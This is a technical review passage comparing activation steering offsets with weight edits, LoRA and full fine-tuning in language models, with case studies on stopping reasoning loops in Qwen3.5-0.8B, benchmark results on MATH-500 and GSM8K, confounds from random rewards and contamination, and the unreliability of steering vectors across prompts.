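The program seeks a $v$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ by at least $\delta$ and leaves productive ones almost unchanged. No $v$ satisfies every constraint, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Each solution took about a minute. The result used eight columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

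The choice of $u$ is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues report that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own answers. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) built a "textbook" edit from Qwen's own answers, using the 64 neurons that add most along the direction. It scored only 27.4%. But Barry also computed a direction from Qwen's answers, and it scored 47.8% with the linear program. A well-chosen $v$ may therefore make up for much of the weakness in $u$, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

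The higher accuracy with Astra's edit does not by itself show that the edit improved Qwen's reasoning. Yang and colleagues left the weights unchanged, kept the same token limit, and turned off the mode in which Qwen thinks before answering. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.6% to 48.6%, compared with the 51.7% they measured for Astra's edit, so turning off thinking produced 93% of the edit's gain. On the school math problems in GSM8K, it produced 82% of the gain.

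The unedited model looped in all four attempts on 426 MATH-500 problems. Of the edited model's correct answers to these problems, 97.7% were to ones the unedited model could also solve with at least one of eight changes to how it generates text, such as a higher temperature or a forced end to its thinking. The edit seems mostly to have let Qwen use ability it already had. But it also made single answers more reliable, beating the best of these changes by 3 points on MATH-500 and 9 on GSM8K.

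Takehi's group had reported a similar limit themselves. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra found no edit that meaningfully improved its performance in mathematics.

Edits to quite different parts of the network have stopped the same loops. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised accuracy from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing only the end of the network. It rescaled the final normalisation, which has the same effect as a higher sampling temperature, and the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. Rescaling the normalisation alone gave an accuracy of about 21%.

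In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra run the search three times, and each time it chose $W_{\text{down}}$ in the last layer. One search changed 1,023 numbers in a single column and gained 29 points on MATH-500. Another made a rank-one edit to more than a million numbers and gained 5 points. Both edits have the form $uv^\top$, but in the single-column edit $v has only one non-zero entry, so the amount added is proportional to the activation of one neuron. The third search changed nearly two million numbers and gained 27 points.

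Because there are so many ways to end a loop, Astra's success is weak evidence that $u$ causes looping in the unedited model. Hu's group also ran searches on other tasks and on the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of their 16 searches.

### A constant vector stored in the weights

In the same looping model, one weight edit did amount to an offset. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) asked whether ordinary gradient training could stop the loops while changing no more weights than Astra had.

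He first had Qwen answer training problems with thinking turned off and kept 7,111 correct answers. He rewrote each as a short piece of thinking that ends and leads to the answer. He then measured the gradient of every weight on these examples and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. The scores below are for MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights trained | How he chose them | Accuracy |
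| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 15.4% |
| 140 | Largest gradient | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradient | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | Largest gradient | 45.5% |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |

The last row shows that with 131,072 trainable weights, random positions work almost as well as carefully chosen ones, so Astra's edit is not small for this behaviour. The edits also didn't make Qwen better at mathematics in general. With thinking turned off, the unedited model already scored 41.0%.

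Of the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, 888 were in four columns, all in the matrices that bring the attention output of the first three layers back into the stream. Each column multiplies one entry of the matrix's input. Syed calls such an entry a channel, and these four channels barely vary from token to token. The last column of the next table gives $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, calculated from his measurements.

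| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Constant share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0, channel 1105 | 2.244 | 0.176 | 99.4% |
| Layer 0, channel 826 | −2.126 | 0.445 | 95.8% |
| Layer 1, channel 1583 | −2.198 | 0.354 | 97.5% |
| Layer 2, channel 1492 | −2.688 | 0.067 | 99.9% |

The linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B have no bias terms, but training can add a nearly constant vector $b$ by changing the weight column for channel 1105 by $b/2.244$. The amount added varies by only about 8%.

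The gradient shows why training would find these columns. For column $w_c$, which multiplies the entry $x_{c,t}$ at token $t$, it is

$$\nabla_{w_c} L = \sum_t x_{c,t}\,\nabla_{y_t} L \;\approx\; \mu_c \sum_t \nabla_{y_t} L$$

when the entry stays near its mean $\mu_c$. The sum on the right is the gradient of an offset, which is large when the same shift would help at many tokens. An entry that fluctuates around zero multiplies the terms of the sum by positive and negative numbers, so they largely cancel. Syed explains the pattern in similar terms: the training examples all ask the model to finish sooner, and a constant channel is the cheapest place to put a constant push.

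To test this, he trained only those four columns, 4,096 weights in all, and reached about 45%. Training four random columns of the same matrices gave about 20%. He then converted the trained columns into one vector for each of the three layers,

$$b_L = \sum_{c \in C_L} \mu_c\,\Delta w_c,$$

where $C_L$ contains the edited channels of layer $L$ and $\Delta w_c$ is the change to column $c$. Finally he restored the original weights and added the three vectors while the model ran.

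On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the edited columns, and 11.5% unmodified. The three-problem difference between the vectors and the edit is too small to show which is better. On a set of fixed texts, the model's most likely next token matched the edited model's 98.1% of the time with the vectors and 93.2% of the time without them. The vectors were slightly less effective at making the model end its thinking, which it did on 57 of the 96 problems with the vectors, 69 with the edited columns, and one with neither.

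So in this case, fine-tuning mainly learned a constant vector. But the test doesn't cover all of the 1,398-weight edit. The 510 weights outside the four columns scored about 33% on their own, more than the 25% from the 888 weights inside them, and their effect may well depend on the input. Location also mattered, since accuracy was only about 21% when Syed summed the three vectors and stored the total in a single column of layer 0.

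Astra's edit is much further from an offset. For the amount its 64 neurons add along $u$, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.93 in layer 15 and 0.76 in layer 19, so by the same formula the constant share is 46% and 37%. In layer 15 the average amount is 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on answers that finish. At $\alpha = 6$ the edit turns these into pushes of about $-0.59$ and $-0.38$. It therefore pushes away from looping even on answers that finish, and pushes harder when the model loops.

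The two edits also differ in how long they let the model think. The 1,398-weight edit's constant push makes the model stop early, sometimes with a wrong answer, while Astra's edit lets it think for longer, so it often runs out of tokens. Under Takehi's settings, with the limit lowered to 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%.

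Syed combined Astra's edit with his 139,750-weight edit at half strength and got 62.2%, using about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. He chose that strength from three values using the test problems, so the figure is somewhat inflated, but a quarter of the strength also gave 59.8%. One explanation he offers is that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the near-constant push ends it in time. Yang's group give reason to doubt that Astra's edit added much ability, but 62.2% is well above the 48.6% they got by turning thinking off, so thinking at length seems to help Qwen when the thinking ends.

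### What fine-tuning can do that steering cannot

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering and fine-tuning more generally by asking how a small change of either kind alters the output of a feed-forward block. They use the gated block found in Llama and Qwen models,

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h).$$

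Suppose someone adds a small $\Delta h$ to the block's input. To first order, meaning that terms with the square of the change are small enough to ignore, the output changes by

$$W_{\text{down}}\Big[\phi'(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h) \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h) \;+\; \phi(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\Delta h)\Big].$$

Fine-tuning changes the three matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$. To first order, the resulting change in the block's output has the same form as the change from steering, with $\Delta W_{\text{gate}}\,h$ in place of $W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h$, $\Delta W_{\text{up}}\,h$ in place of $W_{\text{up}}\Delta h$, and an extra term, $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m$. Steering before the block can therefore reproduce the effect of changes to the gate and up matrices if a single $\Delta h$ satisfies both $W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h = \Delta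 W_{\text{gate}}\,h$ and $W_{\text{up}}\Delta h = \Delta W_{\text{up}}\,h$, but that $\Delta h$ usually has to vary with $h$.

In this comparison, steering at the block's input cannot produce the extra term, $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m$. Steering at the output can add it directly if the addition may depend on the input, but a fixed offset there can match only the term's average over tokens. The advantage of a fixed offset at the input is that the nonlinear function turns it into a change that varies with the text.

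Adila and colleagues argue for a third position, after the skip connection, where the layer has already added the feed-forward output back to the residual stream. Their reference point is the exact change that steering would need to make,

$$\delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}},$$

measured at the end of a layer. This difference includes changes to attention and changes inherited from earlier layers. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40 to 70% as large as the full output of the layer, so a correction computed from the feed-forward output alone has less to work with. After the skip connection, a steering function can use the whole stream.

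Only steering that depends on the input has this advantage, since a fixed offset usually has the same effect at either position. The group's methods came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, but this can't be attributed to constant offsets because the group trained functions of the activation.

Their $\delta$ suggests a way to check whether a fixed offset could replace most of the fine-tuning at a given layer of any fine-tuned model. The fixed offset closest to $\delta$ in squared distance is its average over tokens, so this could work only if the individual values of $\delta$ stay close to that average.

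Even steering that depends on the input has limits, and so does fine-tuning a single block. Consider a stream with one number, $x$, and a block that adds $F(x) = \max(x, 0)$. The output is 2 for $x = 1$ and $-1$ for $x = -1$. Suppose the task calls for $2x + F(x)$, which is 3 and $-2$:

- A fixed offset fails, because one output has to rise by 1 and the other has to fall by 1.
- Rescaling the output after the skip connection multiplies both values by the same factor. A factor of 1.5 gives 3 and $-1.5$.
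- Fine-tuning the block's output weight changes only $F(x)$, which is zero at $x = -1$, so that output stays at $-1$.
- Halving the output weight and then doubling the total gives $2(1 + 0.5) = 3$ and $2(-1 + 0) = -2$, as required.

In general, fine-tuning the block's output leaves $x$ unchanged, while linear steering after the skip connection treats $x$ and $F(x)$ as a unit. Adila and colleagues therefore trained both together and gained up to 3.8% over the better of the two methods alone. This worked only after they forced the two updates to be orthogonal, because otherwise both learned much the same thing. Syed's combination fits that pattern, since the vectors behind his edit were already almost orthogonal to Astra's $u$, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10.

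### Removing, storing and serving a change

Setting an offset's strength to zero undoes it, but undoing a weight edit requires the original values or a precise record of the changes. Subtracting the edit may not restore the original weights exactly, because each weight is rounded to 16 bits when saved. Rounding erased some of Astra's edit, so only 130,188 of the 131,072 weights it was meant to change differ from the original in the published model.

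The number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to how much storage it needs. Syed's three vectors contain 3,072 numbers and take up about 6 kilobytes. Astra's edit needs even less, because it can be rebuilt from the original model using two directions of 1,024 numbers each, a list of 128 columns and the strength. A full fine-tune can't be described this compactly, so it usually needs a complete second copy of the model.

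To apply an offset, the software must add the vector at the right place on every forward pass, but one copy of the model can serve many users with different vectors or strengths. A model with edited weights runs on unmodified software, an advantage that *Tree-Ising* claims for its own weight edits.

An operator doesn't always have to choose between adding an offset and editing weights. Li's group saved their offsets as bias terms in a Llama 2 model. Where a model's design has no place for a bias, a nearly constant channel can hold an approximate one. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes another way to turn steering into weight edits. It computes difference-of-means vectors from attention and feed-forward outputs and uses the same vectors for activation steering and for weight edits to individual components, so the choice of vector doesn't confound a comparison between the two.

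Weight edits have an advantage when a change should apply only in some contexts. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary steering vectors apply regardless of context. In a weight edit, $v$ can control when the change applies. If $v \cdot x$ is near zero except when a certain phrase appears, the edit adds $u$ only then. An operator can get a similar result with an offset, but needs a separate classifier to switch it on and off.

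Changing a single fact requires a gate of this kind. Suppose a company has a new chief executive and the model still gives the old name. An offset that favours the new name would favour it in every answer, including those about other companies. Several methods instead insert facts with a rank-one edit to a feed-forward matrix. Let $k$ be the input to that matrix when the model processes the company's name, and $y^*$ the output that leads to the correct answer. The simplest choice is

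$$u = y^* - Wk, \qquad v = \frac{k}{\|k\|^2}.$$

Since $v \cdot k = 1$, the edited matrix gives $Wk + u = y^*$, as intended. For any other input $k'$, it adds $u$ scaled by $k \cdot k' / \|k\|^2$. If $k = (1,0)$, an unrelated company at $(0,1)$ is unaffected, but one at $(0.8, 0.6)$ receives 80% of the change, so the model may name the same chief executive for it. A practical method has to account for such nearby inputs when choosing $v$. Another approach, Transformer-Patcher, adds one new neuron for each correction.

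### Steering with differences between weights

The contrast that produces a steering vector can also be applied to weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes contrastive weight steering, which starts with a model that has weights $\theta_0$. The researcher uses a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to make the model show a trait, collects its answers to simple questions, and does the same for the opposite trait. Fine-tuning on each set, with the system prompt removed, gives two new models with weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$. The steered model is

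$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

The subtraction should largely cancel what the two sets share, as a difference of means does. Here, they share the format and subject matter of the training questions.

The training questions are deliberately narrow because future developers may be able to judge an AI system's behaviour only in situations much simpler than those it is used in. The trait therefore needs to carry over to unfamiliar situations, and weight steering often generalised further than activation steering. This is probably because a weight difference can produce a different shift for each input, whereas an offset applies the average shift from the training questions to every input. Weight steering also has far more parameters to fit and takes two fine-tuning runs, while a contrast vector needs no fine-tuning.

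## How much behaviour an offset can change, compared with fine-tuning and prompting

In most experiments on solving mathematics problems, offsets have come within a few points of full fine-tuning, even though the problems vary widely and an offset adds the same shift to every input. It is less clear what this means, because nearly all the evidence comes from one family of models, and from tests whose problems those models may have seen in training.

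### Training with known answers

Sinii and colleagues published two versions of their study, with different training data. In the first, from May 2025, they trained four models on either GSM8K or MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and tested every model on both. The table shows how many percentage points the offsets scored above or below full fine-tuning.

| Trained on, tested on | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
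| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, GSM8K | −5.1 | −6.6 | −6.1 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, MATH | +7.9 | −4.2 | +6.0 | +1.9 |
| MATH, MATH | +6.9 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| MATH, GSM8K | +1.0 | −6.2 | −6.9 | −1.0 |

The gaps between offsets and full fine-tuning range from −6.9 to +7.9 points and average −1.5. In all 16 cases, offsets gave at least 80% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8% with offsets and to 78.9% with full fine-tuning. Offsets did best when the model was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, possibly because training so few numbers makes overfitting less likely.

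Sinii and colleagues presented the second version at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They trained seven models on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problems, and averaged the scores over six tests, including MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad.

| Model | Untrained | Offsets | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
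| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The paper concludes that offsets match full fine-tuning on every model except the last, where they gave about 70% of fine-tuning's gain. Each 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one offset per layer adds 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

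The two versions share some models and a test, which helps explain why the gaps shrank. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.3% with offsets and 70.4% with full fine-tuning in May. With the new training data, the offsets caught up at 70.8%, while full fine-tuning barely changed at 70.1%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the offsets lost their 6.9-point lead because full fine-tuning improved from 44.5% to 58.4%. Much of the May gap, in either direction, therefore seems to come from the training data and settings rather than from a fixed limit on what offsets can do. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, offsets trailed full fine-tuning on MATH in both versions, by 5.3 and 4.1 points.

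Whether offsets match full fine-tuning also depends on how good the fine-tuning is. On OlympiadBench, one of the six tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.6% with offsets and 37.2% with the group's own full fine-tuning. The group also lists 47.9% for another project's full fine-tuning and 47.7% for a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Those projects used their own data and settings, so the 11-point difference doesn't show that offsets would have failed under the same conditions. But nobody has shown offsets matching the best fine-tuned versions of these models.

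Training offsets instead of the full model saves a lot of memory and time. For Qwen2.5-14B, the optimiser's running statistics take up 240 kilobytes instead of 13.8 gigabytes. After every step, reinforcement learning also has to send the updated parameters to the software that generates answers. Over 314 steps, this took 34 seconds for the offsets and 52 minutes for the full model.

### Training without labels

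Vakada and colleagues compared offsets with full fine-tuning on MATH-500, training each on majority votes and, separately, on correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Offsets, majority votes | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Offsets, correct answers | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, majority votes | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answers | 87.9% | 85.1% |

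For Qwen2.5-7B, the offsets come within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning when both learn from majority votes. Using correct answers instead raises the fully fine-tuned model's score by another 11 points, to 87.9%, but doesn't improve the offsets' score. However, the same 500 problems were used for both training and testing. A fully fine-tuned model can memorise 500 answers, so its score may be a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

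The offsets also raised scores on problems they had not been trained on. When Vakada's group applied them to 4,500 other MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 46.3% to 70.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 52.5% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.8 points lower than on the training problems, but the test settings may explain part of that gap. In a second evaluation with a different length limit, the same kind of offsets gave only 72.0% on the training problems. In that evaluation, offsets trained on DeepScaleR with correct answers gave 75.6% on problems outside their training set.

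Gains on images and sound were smaller, between 3.5 and 5.9 points, and the group checked by hand where they came from. On LogicVista, the offsets corrected 77 answers and spoiled 47, with no single cause. On AI2D, a diagram test, part of the gain came from answers that the grading program could now read. The audio result on MMAU is the weakest. About two-thirds of the gain came from one question template, which asks how many words contain a certain stressed or unstressed sound. The steered model's explanations did not support its counts, and it seems to have learned to favour smaller numbers, which are more often right. On the other 847 questions, the gain was 1.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

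### The tokens nearest to the vectors

Researchers can guess what a trained offset does by finding the tokens whose output vectors point in the most similar direction. Sinii's group did this for offsets trained on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had OpenAI's o3 sort the 50 nearest tokens for each offset into topics. The tokens for layer 2 were programming terms and proper names. Those for layer 17 included "correctness", "necessity" and "confirmation", and those for layer 30 included "because", "therefore" and "however". The group suggest that the middle layers check the reasoning and the last ones connect its steps.

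This is plausible for layer 30, where almost nothing follows the offset. The layer-2 vector passes through nearly thirty more layers, which can transform it, as the group acknowledges. A language model asked to find topics in a list of tokens will also tend to report some even when there are none.

Vakada and colleagues compared the tokens closest to their label-free vectors with those closest to the vectors trained on DeepScaleR. The two lists had no tokens in common at any depth they compared, which is a reason for more caution. In the later layers, the label-free vectors were closest to "solve", "therefore" and the command that puts a box around the answer. The DeepScaleR vectors were closest to "simplify" and, at the end, to "To", the opening word that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* traced in a related model.

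Both sets corrected largely the same problems, although their nearest tokens suggest two quite different interventions. Of the 266 problems that the unsteered model got wrong, both sets corrected 129, only the DeepScaleR vectors corrected 26, and only the label-free ones corrected 17. If the sets had corrected problems independently, they would have had about 85 in common, though some extra overlap is expected because some problems are easier than others.

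### Whether the ability was already there

Sinii et al. assume that an offset can only amplify features a model already has. If so, their results show that the models could already do the mathematics before the offsets were trained. The BitFit paper similarly suggested that fine-tuning mostly exposes existing knowledge. The small number of trained parameters doesn't by itself prove that the ability was already there, so that claim needs separate evidence.

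When Vakada and colleagues sampled many answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and took the most common one, it was correct on 73.4% of MATH-500, compared with 45.9% for a single greedy answer. The offsets raised accuracy to 76.7%, only 3.3 points above the vote, so for this model training mostly made one answer as good as the most common of many. Voting explains less of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it reached 65.5% and the offsets reached 79.5%, though a model can be capable of solving a problem even when most of its attempts fail.

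Some of the hidden ability is a matter of how the model presents its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.9% on MATH-500 before training and 57.5% with offsets. The reward in Sinii's experiments required a boxed answer, and a model that leaves out the box or never stops writing gets no credit for correct mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that prompting Qwen base models with the official chat format sharply lowers their scores, so their starting accuracy probably underestimates their ability.

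Rewards with no information in them provide a stranger test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards therefore gave about three-quarters of the gain. They should give none on average. If the reward $r$ has nothing to do with the answer $y$, then

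$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

because every answer is as likely to receive a positive weight as any other. Something besides the reward must be moving the model, and the review lists three candidates.

The first is clipping, which many algorithms use to limit how far a token's probability can move in one update, often to between 80% and 120% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but the limit never stops a token at 0.9 from rising, because its upper limit is 1.08. Random updates then favour whatever the model already tends to write, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in code, which helps it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are.

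The second candidate is contamination: the model saw the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its own training data does not overlap with the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not rule out contamination from the test problems. The third candidate is that strong models in general improve under random rewards. Researchers have seen such gains outside the Qwen family too.

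*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability training can bring out without feedback on correctness. In one experiment, the "problems" were strings of random tokens. An OLMo 2 model received them either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

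A large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model trained with offsets is no evidence that the training taught it mathematics. Vakada's 4,500 other problems do not resolve this, because they are also from MATH and Qwen may have seen them too. Neither Vakada's nor Sinii's group reports training offsets on random rewards, which would be the natural control.

Results on newer problems and other models are more informative. The AIME 2025 exam was held after Qwen2.5 was released, and gains from random rewards largely disappear on it. With offsets, Sinii and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-14B from 3.3% to 15.4% on this exam and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 3.3% to 12.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 6.7% to 7.0%. The exam has only 30 problems and each untrained model attempted them once, so 3.3% is a single correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gains little or nothing from random rewards, rose from 52.3%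 to 58.7% on MATH-500 with offsets. These gains are unlikely to come from memorisation alone, and they are much smaller than the headline figures.

There is also a mathematical objection to the assumption that offsets can only amplify. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_i u_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

give it random weights $u_i$ and $w_i$ from a normal distribution, freeze them, and train only the biases $b_i$. If the layer is wide enough, then with probability close to one some choice of biases brings $f$ as close as desired to any given continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. A random network has no skills to amplify, so here the biases alone create the behaviour.

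The proof starts from an ordinary network whose weights are chosen to approximate the function. Among enough random neurons, some will have nearly the same weights as each neuron of that network. Training can give these neurons the right biases and switch off the others by making their biases negative enough. For example, if $w_i \cdot x$ never exceeds 3, then $b_i = -4$ makes neuron $i$ output zero for every input.

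The theorem shows that gaining an ability by training only the biases doesn't prove the model already had it. But the theorem needs a network far wider than those in the experiments. Suppose a random weight is close enough to its target one time in ten. Finding a neuron with two inputs and one output weight would then take about 1,000 random neurons, and finding one with 3,584 inputs would take about $10^{3585}$. The offsets of Sinii and Vakada also can't set each neuron's bias separately, because Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons per layer and an offset on the residual stream has only 3,584 numbers to shift them all.

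Offsets depend less on luck in a trained model than in one with random weights, because the trained model already has useful neurons. Offsets might combine these neurons in ways the model never did before, and whether the result counts as latent ability or a new skill depends partly on definition. For the mathematics results, the voting figures and the effect of random rewards favour the simpler explanation that the offsets mostly made existing behaviour more reliable.

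### Prompting and open-ended text

If offsets mainly bring out what a model can already do, a good prompt might do the same. Prompting did better than offsets in *AxBench*, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers. Averaged over the four combinations of model and layer, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2, LoRA 0.615, and the difference-of-means offset 0.239. An offset trained with next-token loss scored 0.026, close to the minimum.

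Later work by Wu and colleagues shows that this last figure was low because the offsets were poorly trained. Their offsets average 0.650 over the same four combinations when trained with the same loss, and 0.720 when trained with RePS. Much of the improvement probably comes from drawing random strengths during training and from more careful tuning. The best offsets are much closer to prompting than *AxBench* suggested, but still score below it. They also beat the 0.615 for LoRA, though that comparison is unfair because the LoRA figure comes from the earlier experiments, which lacked these improvements.

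Prompting has weaknesses that the average score does not capture. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rate methods of adapting models on eight criteria. They find mixed evidence that prompts are reliable, since results can change with the wording or the order of examples. Wu's group tested methods for keeping a concept out of a model's answers. Users could often bypass a written instruction with an adversarial prompt, while interventions trained with RePS resisted these attacks better.

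The concepts in *AxBench* are narrow. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes vectors with a broader purpose, meant to make Qwen3-4B-Base behave as an assistant. The experimenter trained 92,000 to 276,000 parameters on at most 20,000 conversations, which took between 15 minutes and three hours on one consumer graphics card. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded conversations on 25 tasks for helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending each turn properly.

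The best offsets came close to Alibaba's chat version of the model, except at ending turns. With one set at 1.5 times its normal strength, the model usually managed six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's turns as well. At three times normal strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and beyond four times it stopped immediately. Twenty-five simple tasks are too few to show that offsets can replace chat training, and the experimenter's impressions did not always agree with the grades. But the result again fits the idea that offsets draw on abilities the model already has, since a base model's training text includes many conversations with assistants.

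### Where LoRA keeps a lead

Ostermann and colleagues point out that few studies compare steering directly with fine-tuning methods. LoRA is the most useful comparison, because it also trains few parameters but adds an amount that varies from token to token. Sinii and colleagues included it in their May experiments to test whether the offsets were limited by being the same for every token. They applied rank-4 LoRA to $W_{\text{down}}$ in every layer, close to where the offsets are added. In the Llama models, this takes 18 times as many parameters as the offsets.

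LoRA scored higher than the offsets in 13 of the 16 cases, and its average lead over all 16 was 2.2 points. Its largest lead was 7.3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the offsets were 4 to 7 points behind full fine-tuning, while LoRA was within 2 points of it. Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA was still 3.1 points behind full fine-tuning when trained and tested on MATH, so Sinii's group slightly overstate the result when they say that LoRA always closes the gap.

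Vakada and colleagues found the opposite. Their offsets beat rank-16 LoRA on all six tests and rank-64 LoRA on five, although LoRA had about 50 and 200 times as many parameters. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.9% and 75.6% with LoRA, against 76.7% with offsets. The parameter counts suggest an explanation. Rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices of this model needs

$$28 \times 16 \times \big[(3{,}584 + 3{,}584) + (3{,}584 + 512)\big] \approx 5.0 \text{ million}$$

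numbers, which is the figure the group give. Their LoRA therefore probably changed the attention blocks, while the offsets changed the feed-forward output. Sinii's comparison keeps the location nearly the same, so it is the better test of whether variation between tokens helps, and there it helped a little.

The advantage should be small when the same shift is useful at most tokens, as when making a model work step by step or act as an assistant, and larger when the right output depends on details of the input. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an experiment with tasks that differ in this way. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in words. Software records the activations from one run of a model and inserts them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt.

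The original oracle for Qwen3-8B used a LoRA of about 175 million parameters. The experimenter replaced it with two offsets in each of 36 layers, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which makes

$$36 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 = 294{,}912$$

numbers, or about one for every 600 in the LoRA. The training data was similar, with about a million examples. On Taboo, where the oracle has to name a secret word that another model gives hints about but never says, the offsets came close to the LoRA. On PersonaQA, where it has to read off facts about invented people, they did clearly worse. Their accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.8%, or 11.5% when the experimenter primed the model before recording the activations. They were also more sensitive to which text the activations came from.

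Accuracy fell to chance when either the offsets or the recorded activations were removed. With the offsets, the model had therefore learned to use the activations, something it would hardly have practised in ordinary training. But the LoRA reached 60% on PersonaQA's yes-or-no questions without any activations, so not all of its score there comes from reading activations.

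## Why steering works on some inputs and fails on others

An offset can make a behaviour more common on average and still push many individual prompts the wrong way. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the activation differences between paired answers. The experiments cover 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 other questions with two possible answers. The score for a question is

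$$m = \text{logit}(\text{answer showing the behaviour}) - \text{logit}(\text{other answer}),$$

and steering works on that question if it increases $m$.

Braun built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Every kind increased $m$ on average but lowered it on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the kind of prompt. This share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that responded best, $m$ rose by an average of 2.1 to 3.2 logits and fell on 10% to 23% of questions. For the six that responded worst, it fell on about half, as one would expect from a push in a random direction.

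These figures count pushes, and a push in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. For example, if $m$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the probability of the wanted answer (out of the two) falls from 88% to 82%, and the model still gives it.

The same vector can push two prompts in opposite directions because later layers respond differently to each. For a small offset $b$, the change in the score is roughly

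$$m(h + \alpha b) - m(h) \approx \alpha\,\nabla m(h) \cdot b,$$

and the gradient $\nabla m(h)$ depends on the activation $h$. With $b = (3,0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, a prompt whose gradient is $(1,2)$ gains 3, while a prompt whose gradient is $(-1,2)$ loses 3.

### Predicting which behaviours respond

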